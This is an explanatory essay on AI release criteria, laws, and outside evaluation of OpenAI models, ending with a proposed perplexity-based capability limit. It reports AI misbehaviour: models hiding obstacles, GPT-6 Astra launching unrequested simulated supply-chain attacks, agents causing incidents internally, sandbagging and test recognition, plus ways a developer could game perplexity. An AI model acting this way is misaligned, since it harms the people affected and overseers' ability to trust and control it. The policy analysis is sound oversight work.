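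The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra proves that OpenAI's behaviour criteria can block a release. It is weak evidence of how strict they are, because even a lax criterion would block a model that behaved badly enough. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the scores of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests, along with the thresholds and the dates on which it set them. If the three models hid obstacles in 10%, 30% and 12% of cases, for example, withholding the second and releasing the third would look consistent. If the figures were 10%, 13% and 12%, the different decisions would need another explanation, perhaps the scope test results or a lower bar for GPT-6.2 Astra.

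## Laws and outside evaluators that check a developer's criteria

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra under criteria that nobody outside the company could inspect. Since then, outside checks on developers have grown. European and American laws penalize developers for breaking some of the rules they write for themselves, and OpenAI has agreed to let outside evaluators work on its premises. These checks make it harder for a developer to ignore its criteria, but they do less to ensure that the criteria are good.

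### What the European Code requires before release

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can show that it meets these duties by signing the Code of Practice of July 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria.

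The framework must set out in advance how the developer will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. It normally does this with capability tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer may place the model on the market only if it finds the risks acceptable. Requiring an unreached tier is useful because a scale can run out of tiers. OpenAI's cyber scale, for example, has none above Critical.

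The Code also sets a standard for the tests behind the decision. Testers must try hard enough that neither weak prompting nor deliberate underperformance hides what a model can do, and they must match the effort of a realistic attacker. This improves on several companies' policies, which didn't mention elicitation, though someone still has to judge how much effort is enough.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this testing if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one whose risks it has already assessed. The developer can also skip it after searching early for qualified evaluators and finding none, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

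Both exceptions are reasonable, since a minor update doesn't need a full outside examination and few organisations can test for dangers such as novel biological weapons. But if each model only has to be "similarly safe" to the one before, safety could slowly decline, a risk OpenAI also took when it accepted slightly worse scores for GPT-5.1. The developer should therefore compare each candidate with the last model that outsiders tested.

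The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will use them.

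The developer still sets its own tiers. To challenge a lax tier, the Commission would have to show that it was inappropriate, which is much harder than showing that a model had crossed it.

### What the American state laws bind

The American state laws leave even more of the content to the developer.

| Law | What a large developer must do | From |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | January 2026 |
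| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Undergo annual audits | 2028 |

California's law also requires the framework to cover internal deployment, which is when several of OpenAI's agents caused trouble. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

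Under this type of law, a company can comply by publishing a lax rule and obeying it. A company with a strict rule takes on more legal risk, even if its models are safer.

An annual audit at least lets someone outside the company see the evidence, but its value depends on what the auditor is asked to check. Anthropic's existing outside check covers whether the company followed its procedures, and an auditor with the same task could approve a badly designed test that the company ran exactly as promised. An audit that also examined the thresholds would be more useful. A yearly audit would still come after many releases, given that OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra within three months.

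The federal government has no equivalent law. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has still had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as one reason for inviting assessors in.

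ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case depends on what OpenAI promised in its published policies, it could show developers how literally a court will read such policies.

### Whether liability makes companies write vaguely

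Suppose the company with the file-deleting agent publishes its rule that a single failure in 300 tasks blocks the release. If it launches after one failure, a prosecutor can prove the violation with the test log alone. If the company had instead promised to launch only when risks were "acceptable", the prosecutor would have to argue about what that word means, so a lawyer choosing between the two rules will recommend the vaguer one.

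Companies also have a reason to write precise rules. A company that follows a precise rule can use its log to prove compliance, whereas a court might read a word like "acceptable" more strictly than the company expected. California's fines are also small. A company that expects to lose $50 million from a week's delay won't choose its wording, or even its launch date, to avoid a $1 million penalty. Damage to its reputation and the cost of a lawsuit probably matter more.

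OpenAI has separate documents for its legal obligations and its more ambitious commitments. OpenAI (2026) described its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, as focused on specific regulatory obligations. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Regulators can more easily use a document written for them, but the separation also lets a company argue that the law never covered its stronger promises.

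Stelling and colleagues provide the best evidence of how vague the frameworks are. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51%.

| Area | Best practice among the twelve, combined | Median company |
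|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% |

Much of the wording is loose, as the incentive would predict. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe". Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps such as pausing development. They also tended to promise to develop safeguards, as OpenAI did for Critical models, rather than specify them.

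Fear of liability can't be the main cause of the vagueness, because the study dates from 2025 and California's fines took effect the following January. Part of the vagueness reflects ignorance. In risk analysis, even the companies' best practices combined score only 28%, which suggests that nobody in the industry knows how to write those criteria well. Governance, by contrast, doesn't depend on a scientific breakthrough. Any company can appoint a senior risk officer, yet the median score for having one was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored nothing for internal audit. In governance, the companies seem to have preferred to keep their freedom.

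Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on whether it contains a commitment, not on how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Their benchmark also comes from industries with decades of accidents to learn from, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it manages a third of its risks.

To test the incentive properly, someone would have to score the frameworks again now that companies are liable for breaking them. The timing of Anthropic's decision to drop its general pledge to pause is only weak evidence. The decision came less than two months after the Californian law took effect, but Anthropic cited competition as its reason and had begun loosening its rules in 2024. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had already weakened without clear justification. They published the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, which should make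 a second round fairly easy to compare with the first.

A legislature can reduce the incentive to write vague criteria by specifying what a framework must contain, as the European Code partly does. If every company has to name a test, a threshold and an owner for each criterion, vague wording is a violation.

### How much access an outside tester needs

The European Code entitles outside evaluators to "appropriate" access, information and time but doesn't define "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

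| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the tester sends questions and reads the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the tester also sees some internals, such as the probability of each word | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: the tester can examine all the internal activity and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the result |

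Giving testers more access mainly reduces the risk that they miss a dangerous ability. With AL3 access, for example, a tester can retrain a model that refuses and ask again. Word probabilities also make scores less noisy, because they show how close the model came to a different answer.

Developers worry, with some reason, that testers will leak their secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a tester can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and that a tester who works for several companies may carry knowledge between them. They argue that companies can manage these risks as other industries do, with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. That seems right for an organisation with a handful of vetted staff, though the safeguards take up employees' time.

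For outside evaluators, time with a model matters as much as access to it. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while other assessments can last more than 20 working days. A tester can run existing tests in four days, but a month also allows time to discover that a test is broken, repair it and run it again.

Under this scheme, any test that a developer uses as a release criterion may require AL3, which outsiders have rarely had. All three levels concern only the model, so a tester checking whether the company followed its own rules also needs its records of failed candidates, retests and exceptions.

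### The British test of GPT-6 Astra

The AI Security Institute's study of GPT-6 Astra shows that an outside test can find dangerous behavior but has little force. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The targets were outside the task, and the whole environment was simulated.

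The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. OpenAI (2026) had argued in August that outside cyber tests with lowered safeguards measure underlying capability, not how public products behave. That caveat applies to the 29.2% rate. If the classifiers stopped 95% of such attacks, for example, the rate would fall to about 1.5%.

The switched-off filter is a weaker answer to the finding itself, because it lets an attack through but doesn't explain why the model started one. The comparison with Sol also suggests that the tendency to start attacks grew more than fourfold between the two models. That matters for internal use, where employees may run a model without the public product's filters.

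The institute published its results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI may have seen some of them earlier, since the test used a pre-release version, but customers couldn't consider them before giving Astra access to their code. The institute also has no legal power to stop a release. A finding like this could work as a release criterion only if the developer agreed beforehand to wait for the result and specified what rate would block the launch.

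Testing a model just before release also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on both the model and the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. An outsider can't learn about those procedures by sending the model questions.

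Outside testing can also cause incidents. OpenAI reported in August that two of its testing partners had found cases where a model acted outside the intended boundaries of the test. Testers who remove a model's safeguards therefore need containment at least as strong as the developer's.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

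| Assessor | What it examines | Scope and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a broader study of monitoring still under negotiation |
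| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Transluce's work is the most relevant to release criteria because it examines the tests rather than the model. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will see unpublished evaluations, transcripts from earlier runs, safety case documents and the raw chain of thought of a handful of models. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. Outsiders would have needed that information to understand why GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra were treated differently.

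The pilot allows far more time than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they had six days on site and so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### What the assessors may publish

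Apollo and Transluce write their own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information. Apollo's terms don't allow OpenAI to request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations may tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined. If a dispute over Transluce's terms can't be settled with OpenAI's staff, Transluce can take it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

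These terms are better than those METR had in June, when it disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied four developers, had already shown a useful alternative. In it, METR stated that it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted, which lets readers learn whether the missing evidence mattered even though they can't see it.

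Two restrictions remain serious. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although many known incidents involved such models. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a team retested a candidate until it passed. If Apollo finds the failed runs in the records, it can publish the finding. If it can't find them and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it works badly when the problem is that records are missing.

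### The gap between the pilot and the promise

Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

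OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

Some limits on access are justified, because an outsider who could read every message would see trade secrets and private conversations unrelated to safety. But Altman knew that when he promised "employee-like" access, and an assessor who has to request each item can only ask for what they already suspect is there. Mowshowitz quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. Balesni wrote that he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all,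 and nobody had a good answer.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could find a model's behaviour acceptable without learning whether someone had overridden a failed test. METR's part of the pilot is also narrower than the broad survey of misalignment it had proposed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive".

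The dispute had escalated by early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a complaint from Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, that OpenAI had narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training". If that is right, Apollo can't answer most of its questions, including whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use. Its right to explain what it couldn't assess may then be the most valuable part of the agreement.

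Independence also depends on money and future work. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its role resembles contract work. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which help. It would help more if someone other than OpenAI chose the assessors. (Mother Jones, which makes a similar criticism, has an interest too, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

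### Limits that all developers would share

A company that stops at its own threshold may fall behind one that doesn't. At the end of November, both OpenAI and Anthropic proposed rules for the whole industry. The Greek technology site Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed laws on the pace of frontier development a few hours before OpenAI published its plan.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits would rise as safety measures improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people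 can still monitor the models. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

The main detail so far is the yardstick. Eight days earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

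−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data | Perplexity, assuming natural logarithms | What OpenAI associates with it |
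|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 and productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | New abilities that OpenAI can't yet name |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a capability level that none of them will pass until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. He doesn't claim to know what a model with a given score will be able to do, and says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear where. This uncertainty supports basing the limit on general ability, since tests for known dangers can't detect unknown ones.

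Another advantage of perplexity over most tests in this field is that developers can measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning has trained the model to produce answers that graders reward. This makes deliberate underperformance less likely. The model also only has to predict text, with no pass mark to reason about.

### How a developer could game perplexity

Once a limit exists, a developer that wants to continue has a reason to make its model look worse at prediction. It could do this by cutting text into longer tokens, without changing the model's predictions. Suppose the model's total error on a file, the sum before dividing by *N*, is 228. If the developer's software cuts the file into 300 tokens, the log-perplexity is 228/300 = 0.76. If it cuts the same file into 240 longer tokens and the total error stays the same, the log-perplexity is 0.95. On OpenAI's scale, 0.76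 corresponds to groundbreaking mathematics, and 0.95 falls somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Dividing the error by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes that problem, but the developer can still choose the text. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so a model with little training on code would score badly even if it did well at other tasks. Infocom notes that outsiders can't verify figures from private code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

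The largest loophole requires no cheating, because perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower perplexity, even though it greatly increases what a model can do. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all the progress from reasoning models. A developer could stop the first stage just short of the limit, then use all its computing power for reinforcement learning. OpenAI therefore wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but those would bring back the problems of saturation, cheating and models recognizing tests.

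The scale is also harder to interpret at low scores. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, a drop from 0.99 to 0.93 would remove 15% of the avoidable error, while an equal drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38%. Small measurement errors would therefore matter more as models became more dangerous.

Ajeya Cotra of METR still calls perplexity a natural metric for setting limits, and Mowshowitz wants every developer to publish its scores. He notes that Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations but hasn't named a concrete alternative. Publishing scores is worthwhile even before they can be compared between companies, because a sudden drop in one company's series of scores would still be a warning.

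A binding limit would require an outside body to hold a large secret collection of varied text, score every model on it per character, and replace the text regularly. The scoring requires access to each model's word probabilities, which is grey-box access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. The evaluators would also have to test the finished model after reinforcement learning and apply a separate limit to what it can do. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play, so for now a developer that exceeded a limit would face only objections from its competitors.
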